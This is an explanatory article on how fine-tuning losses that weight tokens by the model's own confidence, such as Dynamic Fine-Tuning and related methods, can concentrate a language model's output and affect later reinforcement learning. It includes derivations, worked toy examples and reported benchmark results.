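# How supervised fine-tuning on high-probability tokens can shrink a language model's output diversity and hurt later reinforcement learning

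## Training on examples, then on the model's own attempts

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to reproduce worked examples, such as written-out solutions to mathematics problems. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own attempts and training strengthens the successful ones. Since 2025, several research groups have changed SFT to put more weight on the parts of an example to which the model already gives a high probability. This often raises the share of problems the model solves on the first try, but it can also concentrate the model's output on a few ways of answering, which may leave RL with less varied attempts to learn from. Researchers disagree about how large this drawback is and what causes it.

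### From scores to text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). A program draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Reinforcement learning researchers call a rule for choosing the next step a policy, and they also call the language model itself a policy.

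Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with a four-word vocabulary and the unfinished text "So long and thanks for". Their example also shows the effect of temperature, a number that the program can divide the logits by before applying softmax. Temperatures below 1 increase the differences between the words' logits.

| Next word | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0.1 |
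|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | almost 0 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | almost 0 |
| Entropy | | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The bottom row gives the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ (using natural logarithms), which measures how spread out a distribution is. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. With four tokens, the maximum is about 1.4.

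A policy's effective support is the set of outputs it produces often enough to appear within a realistic number of samples. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every token remains possible at every temperature, but some become too rare to show up in practice. The chance that "your" appears at least once in 16 draws is more than nine in ten at temperature 1, about two in three at temperature 0.5, and about one in 4,000 at temperature 0.1. At temperature 0.1, then, "your" is no longer in the policy's effective support.

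The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes compound. A solution that needs three tokens as unlikely as "your" has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of being sampled at temperature 1 and about 3 in 10,000 at temperature 0.5. Lowering the temperature doesn't change the model, so a user can reverse the effect, but fine-tuning changes the logits and can build the same sharpening into the model.

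### Learning from examples

An SFT dataset pairs each prompt x with a response y₁, …, yₙ. The token at each position in the response is the target token for that position. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood, −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where π is the policy. A target token with probability 0.44 adds 0.8 to this loss, and one with probability 0.15 adds 1.9. The model always predicts the next token from the example's preceding tokens, never from text it generated itself, a practice that Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing.

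*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits equals the model's distribution minus the target distribution. In SFT the target distribution is one-hot, meaning 1 for the target token and 0 for everything else, and gradient descent moves the logits in the direction opposite to the derivative. If the example continues with "all", one training step raises the logit of "all" by 0.56 units and lowers those of "the", "your" and "that" by 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If the example continues with "your", the step raises the logit of "your" by 0.85 and lowers that of "all" by 0.44.

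The upward push on a target token is thus 1 − p, which is largest for the least likely targets. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) calls such losses "prior-averse" because they push hardest where the example and the pretrained model disagree. This helps the model learn something new, but an unlikely target may also be an error or a quirk of the writer. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that the standard loss does not separate useful surprises from unreliable ones. This problem motivates the newer weighting methods.

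Over many examples, the pushes cancel out when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If half the examples continued with "all" and half with "your", standard SFT would tend toward a probability of one half for each. But when the data contain only one written solution per problem, there is usually only one continuation to match at each position, so the pushes cancel out only when the model gives that continuation a probability of 1. Training normally stops well before that point.

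### Learning from attempts

In RL, the model receives a score for its response instead of an example to imitate. In the variant relevant here, a program can check the response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of a family of reasoning models, describes two such checks. For mathematics, a rule compares the final answer with the known one, and for programming, a compiler runs the code against test cases. The score does not depend on how the model reached its answer.

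DeepSeek introduced its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem, the current policy generates a group of complete responses, or rollouts (64 in the 2024 work and 16 in DeepSeek-R1). The algorithm scores each rollout, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes every token of an above-average rollout more likely and every token of a below-average one less likely, with limits on the size of the update so that the policy doesn't move too far at once. If all rollouts in a group succeed or all fail, their scores equal the average, so the group contributes no gradient from the reward, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes.

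*DeepSeekMath* also writes SFT and GRPO in a common form, in which both adjust the log-probabilities of tokens. SFT takes its tokens from a fixed dataset and gives each the same positive coefficient, while GRPO takes them from the policy's own rollouts and gives them coefficients that can be positive or negative. SFT can therefore raise the probability of a solution that the model would never have written, whereas GRPO can reward a solution only after the model has written it.

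### Why the examples come first

That difference explains why SFT usually comes before RL. RL depends on good responses appearing with non-negligible probability during training (*Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, 2026). SFT on a few worked examples is a way to reach that point with little compute, because it needs no rollouts and every token of an example provides a training signal.

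*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reports a case in which RL had almost nothing to learn from. A 4-billion-parameter model worked on mathematics problems with its long "thinking" mode on and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. In 99.2% of the groups, every rollout received the same reward. With thinking off and a limit of 2,048 tokens, that share fell to 60%. Both settings used the same starting model and training budget, so the comparison did not test the effect of SFT. The checking program could read an answer from only 0.6% of responses in the first setting, compared with 85% in the second, which suggests that much of what a model needs before RL is the ability to finish an answer in the expected form.

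*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) supports the same conclusion for search agents. In its experiments, models reached comparable accuracy with or without SFT before RL, but going straight to RL sometimes led to a collapse into garbled output, which never happened when SFT came first.

DeepSeek skipped SFT for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and applied RL directly after pretraining, on the hypothesis that human ways of reasoning might limit exploration. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore added a small SFT stage, or "cold start", before RL when it trained DeepSeek-R1. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models have followed a similar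 recipe. DeepSeek still holds that SFT can impede exploration, a concern that predates the weighting methods, because the responses people write tend to omit steps such as reflection and checking.

### The claim and its three steps

Two measures recur in this debate. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Avg@k is the mean accuracy over k sampled responses, which estimates the model's accuracy on a single attempt.

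A model's success rate with one sample can be far lower than its success rate with many. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that OpenAI's early programming model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. They also found that the best temperature depends on the number of samples. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 with a single sample and 0.8 when one correct answer in a hundred samples was enough. The same model therefore does better with concentrated output when it has one attempt and with more varied output when it has many.

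Critics of confidence weighting argue that it concentrates a model's output distribution. The method multiplies the loss on each target token by a weight that grows with the probability the model gives that token. In Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), the weight is the current model's probability itself. According to *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026), which makes the argument most fully, tokens that were likely at the start receive larger updates and become nearly certain, so the model samples fewer distinct solutions. On this account, RL then gains less because it can reinforce only what the model samples. A survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describes the same tension as a fundamental trade-off between imitating examples well and keeping the capacity to explore.

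Each link in this chain needs its own evidence. Showing that the weighting narrows the model's next-token distributions requires comparing them after weighted and unweighted training on the same data. Lower entropy in these distributions does not necessarily mean fewer solutions, because many tokens in a solution are connectives or fixed notation. *SED-SFT* (2026) argues that such tokens have little variety worth preserving and that forcing it may even reduce accuracy. A model could lose all variety in these tokens and still be able to prove a theorem in three ways. Testing whether it has lost solutions requires measuring pass@k or comparing the solutions directly.

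The effect on RL is harder to establish because it requires identical RL runs on models that were fine-tuned differently. Even then, the final score matters as well as the gain, since a model that starts higher may gain less only because it has less room to improve. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, report that models with better scores after SFT can finish well behind weaker ones after the same RL. This is what we would expect if SFT hurt RL by reducing diversity, but they attribute it to a mismatch between the source of the examples and the policy that RL trains. A disappointing result after RL therefore does not by itself show that lost diversity was the cause.

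### Narrowing from other causes

This claim is narrower than the claim that any SFT reduces diversity, for which there is good evidence. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of models with openly released checkpoints, through each stage of training. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. After SFT on reasoning traces from two teacher models, average diversity was 62% below that of the base model. A second version, trained further from that checkpoint on data from more sources, was 38% below the base model. Some of the loss is welcome because it comes from removing wrong answers, but on several tasks the correct answers also became more alike.

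All of this happened without confidence weighting, so a drop in diversity between a base model and a DFT checkpoint is weak evidence against DFT. The relevant comparison is between DFT and standard SFT on the same examples. On a medical question-answering task, Wang and colleagues find that standard SFT also moves the model away from its pretrained distribution, but less than DFT does. They argue that the weighting amplifies a tendency already present in ordinary fine-tuning.

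Other papers attribute the narrowing to RL itself. *DeepSeekMath* reported early on that RL made the correct answer the majority answer more often but did not raise pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that RL-trained models solve a narrower range of problems than their base models when both get many attempts. This finding is disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which longer, carefully controlled RL widened the range. RL changed diversity little in the Olmo 3 models. With the base model's diversity set at 100%, the final RL stage added 4 percentage points in one version and removed 5 in the other, and models trained without SFT kept 93% on average. However, that study measured the variety of answers, and a model can lose rare correct solutions without much change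 in average variety.

An experiment on weighting can hold this factor constant by giving every starting point the same RL. The choice of SFT loss matters more if RL mostly redistributes probability among solutions the policy can already produce, because solutions that SFT has pushed out of the effective support are then unlikely to come back. If RL can find new solutions by itself, a narrow start does less harm.

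## Loss functions that favor tokens the model already finds likely

Confidence weighting turns the standard SFT loss into −Σₜ wₜ log pₜ, where pₜ is the model's probability for the target token at position t and the weight wₜ grows with pₜ. Implementations usually apply a stop-gradient to the weight, which means they treat it as a constant when computing the gradient. The weight then multiplies the standard update, so the target token's logit rises by wₜ(1 − pₜ) and every other token's logit falls by wₜ times that token's probability. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* points out that a nonnegative weight can shrink or enlarge this update but cannot reverse it.

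Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, describe the same thing as a change to the training target. A weight w between 0 and 1 has the same effect as replacing the one-hot target with a blend of the example (share w) and the model's current distribution (share 1 − w). Suppose an example continues "So long and thanks for" with "your", which has a probability of 0.15 in the earlier table, and the weight is also 0.15. The blended target gives "your" a probability of 0.28 and "all" 0.37. The training step still raises the probability of "your", but "all" remains more likely than "your" in the target.

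### Why trust the model over the example?

Confidence weighting is easier to justify when the surprising tokens in an example mostly reflect the writer's habits, because much of the standard SFT update then goes toward copying a style.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProFit*, tested whether a token's probability reflects its importance to the reasoning. They had Gemini 3 Pro label the tokens of reference answers as "core" (essential to the reasoning) or "trivial" (interchangeable wording), then computed each token's probability under Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. Core tokens mostly had high probabilities, and most low-probability tokens were trivial. The researchers also tried the more obvious remedy of training on several reference answers per question. This requires more resources, and with three answers instead of one, accuracy on the difficult science questions of GPQA-Diamond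 fell from 34.1% to 33.5%.

*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates exceptions to this pattern with a text that reads "The answer is, umm essentially" followed by a number. A low probability for "essentially" means little, because "basically" would work equally well, but a low probability for the number may mean that the model has the answer wrong. A weight based on probability alone reduces the update in both cases.

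### How Dynamic Fine-Tuning arrives at its weight

The best-known method of this kind is DFT, which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *On the Generalization of SFT*. They wanted to explain why RL often generalizes better than SFT, so they began by writing the SFT gradient as an RL gradient.

Let y* be the example response to a prompt x. Its SFT gradient is −∇log π(y* | x). A basic RL gradient, by contrast, is an average over responses y that the model itself samples, with each −∇log π(y | x) multiplied by the reward for y. To get from one to the other, write the SFT gradient as a sum over all possible responses, using an indicator 1[y = y*] that equals 1 for the example and 0 for everything else. Then multiply and divide each term by π(y | x):

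−∇log π(y* | x) = Σ_y π(y | x) · (1[y = y*] / π(y | x)) · (−∇log π(y | x))

The first factor turns the sum into an average over the model's own responses. SFT can then be read as a form of RL that gives a reward only when the model reproduces the example word for word, and multiplies that reward by 1/π(y* | x). This multiplier is larger for less likely examples, so an example that the model would write once in a thousand attempts counts a thousand times when it appears.

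Wu and colleagues regard this factor as the flaw in SFT because it gives unlikely examples too much influence. They cancel it by multiplying the loss by π(y* | x) under a stop-gradient. Since ∇log π = ∇π / π, the gradient becomes −∇π(y* | x). DFT therefore maximizes the example's probability, whereas standard SFT maximizes the logarithm of that probability. The final method, which takes a one-line code change, applies the weight to each token separately, giving the loss −Σₜ sg(pₜ) log pₜ, where sg marks the stop-gradient.

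The algebra is exact, but it does not show that the 1/π factor does any harm. Standard SFT never samples responses from the model, so it never draws a rare success and weights it by 1,000. The factors π and 1/π cancel in every update, and the gradient on a target token's logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude. Wu and colleagues describe the RL interpretation as only a theoretical lens.

DFT also departs from its derivation by weighting each token separately, since the derivation gives a single weight for the whole response. The support for DFT therefore comes much more from its experiments than from its derivation. Wu and colleagues tested the single weight on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. The model's average accuracy on five benchmarks was 15.75%, slightly below the 15.92% before training, because the probability of a full response is so small that the loss almost vanishes. Using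 the geometric mean of the token probabilities gave 17.21%, and separate token weights gave 31.58%.

### Which tokens receive the largest updates

The push on the target token's logit is 1 − p under standard SFT and p(1 − p) under DFT.

| Probability of the target token | Push under standard SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

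Standard SFT pushes a token with probability 0.01 about ten times as hard as one with probability 0.9. DFT instead pushes the 0.9 token about nine times as hard as the 0.01 token.

"Favoring likely tokens" is a slightly loose description of DFT, because its push on a token is strongest at a probability of one half and is as weak at 0.99 as at 0.01. Above 0.9, DFT and the standard loss behave almost identically. DFT removes the standard loss's strong pull toward unlikely tokens, giving a token at 0.01 a hundredth of its usual push. As an unlikely token gains probability during training, its updates grow until the probability reaches one half, so early differences between tokens can reinforce themselves.

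### What the original experiments found

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection of mathematics problems. They then sampled 16 answers per problem at temperature 1.0. These are the average accuracies over the five benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Before training | Standard SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
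| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |

Standard SFT lowered scores on some of the harder tests where DFT did not. The smallest Qwen model scored 15.88% on Olympiad Bench before training, 12.63% after standard SFT and 27.08% after DFT. DFT also beat standard SFT at all four learning rates tried, so a badly tuned baseline does not explain the gap. GRPO brought the same small model to an average of 32.00%, using four rollouts per problem. DFT came within half a point of that average without sampling any responses, which explains much of its appeal.

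The size of DFT's advantage depends on the examples. When Wu and colleagues switched to about 45,000 program-checked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and trained for three passes, standard SFT reached 29.16% and DFT reached 38.19%. Standard SFT gained 13 points over the untrained model, compared with 2 in the main experiment. Much of its weak result in the main experiment therefore seems to come from the data or the length of training.

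The sampling temperature may also affect the scores. At 1.0, a model sometimes samples unlikely tokens that lead to wrong answers, so a loss that concentrates the output should raise the score somewhat, even if the model has learned no new mathematics. These averages don't show how much of a gain comes from this effect and how much from better reasoning.

DFT did worse than standard SFT where the examples contained facts the model lacked. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries from real users, accuracy was 31.24% before training, 36.62% after standard SFT and 30.14% after DFT. Wu and colleagues attribute this to DFT's weighting, which reinforces the model's existing predictions. They recommend standard SFT for teaching facts and warn that DFT may not suit hard examples or subjects that are rare in the training data. They had not tested DFT on larger models.

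### An earlier method with the same update

Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, had already derived nearly the same rule. Their method, GOLD, also treats imitation as RL on fixed examples and weights each token's update by the model's current probability for it. In the variant that gives every example the same reward, the update is π∇log π = ∇π, as in DFT, apart from practical details such as an optional minimum weight. Two other variants also give more weight to text that people would be likely to write. GOLD starts from a model already trained in the ordinary way.

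On a task of writing questions about a passage, GOLD's equal-reward variant raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text, from 14.23 to 14.96. But perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose from 29 to 111, meaning the reference texts had become much less likely overall. Pang and He attributed the increase to a long tail of tokens that had become very improbable, even though more tokens had a loss near zero.

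One of the other variants beat ordinary training by 1.9 BLEU points with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Its lead grew to 5.3 points with random sampling among the 20 most likely tokens, almost entirely because sampling made the ordinary model worse. If DFT behaves similarly, its lead at temperature 1.0 overstates what it would gain under more conservative decoding.

Pang and He accepted the loss of coverage because, they argued, one good output is usually enough for translation or summarization. They made an exception for creative writing and warned that in open-ended dialogue the model might settle on one common reply. When they then ran RL on the question-writing task, it added about 0.3 BLEU points whether the model had started from GOLD or from ordinary training. That gain is too small to tell whether the starting point mattered.

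### Other weighting rules

ProFit replaces DFT's gradual weight with a cutoff. A target token counts fully toward the loss if its current probability p exceeds a threshold, and not at all otherwise. For tokens that pass, the gradient on the token's logit still has size 1 − p, so the least likely of them get the largest updates.

Li and colleagues study the family of losses (1 − p^α)/α. The gradient is that of the standard loss multiplied by p^α, so the push is p^α(1 − p). The loss becomes standard SFT as α approaches 0, and it is DFT at α = 1. The push peaks at p = α/(1 + α), so α = 10 concentrates training on tokens with probabilities around 0.9.

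*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR) to fine-tune models for a specialty without eroding their other skills. TALR weights each token by exp(−loss/τ), which Wang and colleagues rewrite as p^(1/τ). This puts it in the same family, with α = 1/τ, except that α varies. In the version that Zhang and colleagues ran in their study of SFT before RL, τ is the median of the average losses of the responses in the current batch, and no weight falls below 0.01. As the typical loss falls during training, τ falls and the exponent rises, so a token with a given probability receives less weight late in training than early. The survey by Yu and colleagues gives a normalized form that also divides the weights by their sum, which changes their scale but not their order.

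*Towards On-Policy SFT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces In-Distribution Fine-Tuning (IDFT), which also takes into account the entropy H of the model's next-token distribution. A probability of 0.15 is low if the model strongly prefers another token, but unremarkable if twenty tokens are equally plausible. IDFT therefore computes log p + H, which averages zero for tokens the model samples itself and is strongly negative for tokens it would hardly ever choose. Each token's weight is p^γ, where γ = exp(−(log p + H)). In the four-word example, where H is 1.2, "your" receives a weight of about 0.02. In a flatter distribution with an entropy of 3, the same probability of 0.15 would give a weight of about 0.53.

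*InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) concentrates training on tokens of medium confidence, on the grounds that the model learns little from very likely tokens and that very unlikely ones destabilize it. Because the method reduces the weight of both, it only partly fits the definition of confidence weighting.

Two other losses reweight training without favoring likely tokens. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes EAFT, which weights each position by the entropy of the model's 20 most likely tokens, divided by its maximum possible value, ln 20. The weight is the same whichever token the example contains. EAFT is meant to soften updates where a confident model and the example conflict, but its weight is also small where the model is confident and the example agrees. Focal loss, an older method, multiplies the loss by a power of 1 − p, which gives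 extra weight to tokens the model finds unlikely. Li and colleagues class it as even more prior-averse than standard SFT.

The table applies each rule to the same position, with the example continuing either with "all" or with "your".

| Method | Weight on the target token's loss | Weight for "all" (p = 0.44) | Weight for "your" (p = 0.15) | Grows with p? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
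| DFT | p | 0.44 | 0.15 | Yes |
| ProFit, threshold 0.2 | 1 above the threshold, 0 below | 1 | 0 | Yes, in one step |
| (1 − p^α)/α, with α = 2 | p^α | 0.19 | 0.02 | Yes |
| TALR, with τ = 0.5 | p^(1/τ), with a floor | 0.19 | 0.02 | Yes |
| IDFT | p^γ, with γ = exp(−(log p + H)) | 0.57 | 0.02 | Yes |
| EAFT | Top-20 entropy / ln 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | No |
| Focal loss, with exponent 1 | 1 − p | 0.56 | 0.85 | No, it shrinks |

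The thresholds and exponents here are illustrative. All the confidence-weighted rules in the table use online weights, which are computed from the model as it trains. Some newer methods freeze these weights at their starting values or penalize the model for drifting from its original distribution.

### Strong and weak prior knowledge

Whether confidence weighting helps should depend on how reliable the model's confidence is. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing DFT's objective (α = 1) with the standard loss in subjects that the models knew to different degrees. They roughly gauged how well a model knew a subject by the average probability it gave to the training examples before fine-tuning. This was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 for medical reasoning and 0.01 for puzzles with "figfonts", which are letters drawn with keyboard characters.

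In mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 32.75% with the α = 1 loss and 17.00% with the standard loss, close to the figures Wu and colleagues had reported. In medicine, the two losses gave LLaMA-3.1-8B similar scores, 45.89% and 47.23%. But on the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the right answer 35.20% of the time after standard SFT and never after training with α = 1. Almost every target token in the puzzles had a probability near 0.01, so the α = 1 loss made the gradients about a hundred times smaller and left the model with very little to learn from.

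Li and colleagues also trained with the standard loss but ignored every target token with a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 32.04%, almost the same as with α = 1. So most of the gain in mathematics came from dropping the unlikely tokens, and DFT's weighting of the rest added little.

Losses that favor likely tokens can do worse than standard SFT even in mathematics, where the model's strong prior knowledge is supposed to make them work well. Diao and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models on 19,000 mathematics solutions with correct answers, all from a much larger Qwen model. Standard SFT raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's average score from 43.8% to 66.5%, while DFT raised it only to 55.3% and TALR to 59.5%. The smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct started at 68.3%, rose to 69.4% with standard SFT and fell to 63.5% with DFT. A plausible explanation is that more of the surprising tokens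 are worth learning when the solutions come from a stronger model and have been checked.

The starting model also matters. Liu and colleagues trained several models on 2,000 general instruction examples and averaged their scores on five benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B-Base, standard SFT scored 41.39%, DFT 50.30% and ProFit 52.33%. Most of standard SFT's shortfall came from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where it cut the model's accuracy from 82.50% to 55.43%. With Llama-3.1-8B, DFT scored lowest at 22.38%, behind standard SFT at 26.70% and ProFit at 27.04%. Confidence weighting therefore often raises single-attempt accuracy, but this improvement is far from guaranteed.

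### Weighting tokens and choosing responses

The choice of training examples can also favor what the model already finds likely. In rejection sampling, the model writes several responses to each problem, a program discards the wrong ones, and SFT trains on the rest. Xie and colleagues describe GRAPE, which chooses among existing responses and keeps those with a high likelihood under the model. Both methods change the dataset but not the loss. Every token in a selected response has a weight of 1, so training still strongly raises the probability of an unlikely token at a turning point in the argument. Confidence weighting keeps every response but gives those unlikely tokens little weight.

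The two approaches can be combined, and experiments by Wu and colleagues allow a rough comparison. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answer 100,000 questions four times each and kept about 140,000 correct responses.

| Training examples | Standard loss | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath solutions | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| The model's own correct responses | 23.97 | 35.43 |

Changing the loss raised the average by 11 to 14 points, and changing the examples raised it by 4 to 6. The effects overlap somewhat, probably because a model's own responses contain fewer tokens to which it assigns low probability. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) reports evidence for that link. Fine-tuning on responses from a language model damaged unrelated skills less than fine-tuning on the original answers, and masking the least likely tokens in the original answers reduced the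 damage by a similar amount.

If a model writes two correct solutions to a problem equally often, rejection sampling puts both into the data at about equal rates, and standard SFT on that data tends to preserve the balance. Keeping only the most likely response to each problem would not preserve it. Confidence weighting doesn't protect the balance either when the dataset has one solution per problem, because its weights depend on how likely that solution's tokens are, not on other solutions the model could have written.

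## How the weighting reinforces itself and narrows the model

When training examples continue the same text in different ways, standard SFT tends to give each continuation a probability in proportion to how often it appears, while DFT tends to concentrate probability on one. A calculation for a single position in a text shows why. But the same preceding text rarely recurs in real training data, so how far the calculation applies has to be measured on trained models.

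### Possible outputs and reachable ones

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so confidence weighting cannot shrink a policy's literal support, the set of all possible outputs. It can still greatly shrink the policy's effective support, the set of outputs likely to appear in a given number of samples. An output with probability P has a 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ chance of appearing at least once in n samples. To have an even chance of appearing, it needs a probability of about 4.2% with 16 samples and 1.1% with 64. Drawing more samples reaches more of the model's possible outputs, but an output that is a tenth as likely needs about ten times as many samples to have the same chance of appearing.

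Decoding settings can make a rare token impossible to sample. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set p to 0.8 when they tested their models on mathematics. At that setting, if one token has a probability of 0.9, no other token can be drawn.

### One position, two continuations

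Suppose the same context (a prompt and the text so far) occurs many times in the training data, and token a follows it with frequency qₐ. Let pₐ be the model's probability for that token, and suppose training can adjust the logits at this position freely without affecting any other position.

Standard SFT maximizes Σ qₐ log pₐ, where qₐ is the frequency of token a in the data and pₐ is the probability the model gives it. On average, this moves the logit of token a at a rate of qₐ − pₐ, so the logits stop moving when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data.

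DFT multiplies each of these updates by the model's probability for the target token. The average rate for token a becomes pₐ(qₐ − m), where m = Σ qₐpₐ. This is the gradient of m, so on average DFT maximizes m, the chance that a token drawn from the model matches one drawn from the data. Li and colleagues likewise describe the α = 1 loss as maximizing expected prediction accuracy.

Always guessing the most common outcome is more accurate than matching the data's frequencies. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who guesses heads on a random 60% of the tosses is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while someone who always guesses heads is right 60% of the time. Likewise, Σ qₐpₐ is highest when the model puts all its probability on the most common token. The logarithm in standard SFT prevents this, because the loss on a token grows without limit as its probability approaches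 zero.

Suppose token A comes next 60% of the time in the data and token B 40%, and the model starts by giving A a probability of 0.1 and B 0.9. The gap between the two logits, A's minus B's, determines the model's probabilities.

Under standard SFT, an example of A widens this gap by 1.8 units and an example of B narrows it by 0.2, because SFT pushes hardest on unlikely tokens. The average change is 0.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.0, which equals 2(0.6 − 0.1). Under DFT, an example of A widens the gap by 0.18 and an example of B narrows it by the same amount, so the average change is 2(0.1)(0.9)(0.6 − 0.4) = 0.036. With two tokens, every example has an equal effect under DFT, whatever probabilities the model currently assigns. The majority token therefore keeps gaining probability even after it exceeds its share of the data.

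Solving the two equations gives A's probability over time. One unit of time corresponds to 1,000 average updates with a step size of 0.001.

| Time | Probability of A under standard SFT | Probability of A under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

DFT first gives A too little probability compared with the data, then too much. B remains the most likely for a long time, as it was at the start, while A stays far below 60%. A's probability later rises past 60% and keeps rising until B has almost disappeared. If the model had started with 90% on A, standard SFT would have lowered it toward 60%, while DFT would have raised it further from the beginning.

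A higher learning rate would shorten DFT's delay, and the AdamW optimizer that Wu and colleagues used already partly compensates for small gradients. But neither changes DFT's final result or removes the differences between positions. With the same data, the logit gap still moves 25 times as fast where A's probability starts at 0.5 as where it starts at 0.01.

### The same result from complete training rounds

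Hu and colleagues reach the same result with a different argument. They divide training into rounds, compute the weights at the start of each round, and assume that each round reaches the optimal distribution for those weights. Each token's new probability is then proportional to qₐpₐ, its data frequency times its old probability. After k rounds, it is proportional to the starting probability times qₐᵏ. As k grows, the probability of the most common token in the data approaches 1, provided no other token is equally common and its starting probability is above zero.

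In the two-token example, the odds of A against B grow by a factor of 1.5 in each round. A overtakes B in the sixth round and reaches a probability of 0.997 after twenty rounds. Assuming complete rounds overstates how quickly DFT changes which token is most likely. In Hu and colleagues' formula, the odds grow by the same factor whatever the starting probabilities, but an actual gradient step is small, and it is close to zero when one token has almost all the probability.

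Their analysis also shows that if the weights stay frozen at their starting values, training tends toward a fixed distribution proportional to qₐ times the starting probability, which here means 0.14 for A and 0.86 for B. Both tokens keep some probability, so the eventual collapse onto one token comes from recomputing the weights as the model changes, not simply from favoring likely tokens. But even with frozen weights, the model ends up much closer to its old preference than to the 60/40 split in the data.

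### How a head start grows

With only two tokens, DFT always moves toward the more common one in the data, however slowly. With three or more, the model's starting probabilities can also affect which token gains first. Suppose the data continues with A, B and C at rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the model starts by giving them probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5.

| Token | Frequency in the data | Starting probability | Logit change under standard SFT | Logit change under DFT |
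|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.40 | +0.024 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | +0.056 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.080 |

B already has the right probability, so standard SFT leaves its logit unchanged and raises A's. DFT raises B's logit more than twice as fast as A's, although A is the more common continuation. A would still become more probable than B eventually, but the gap between them widens first, and training may well stop before it closes.

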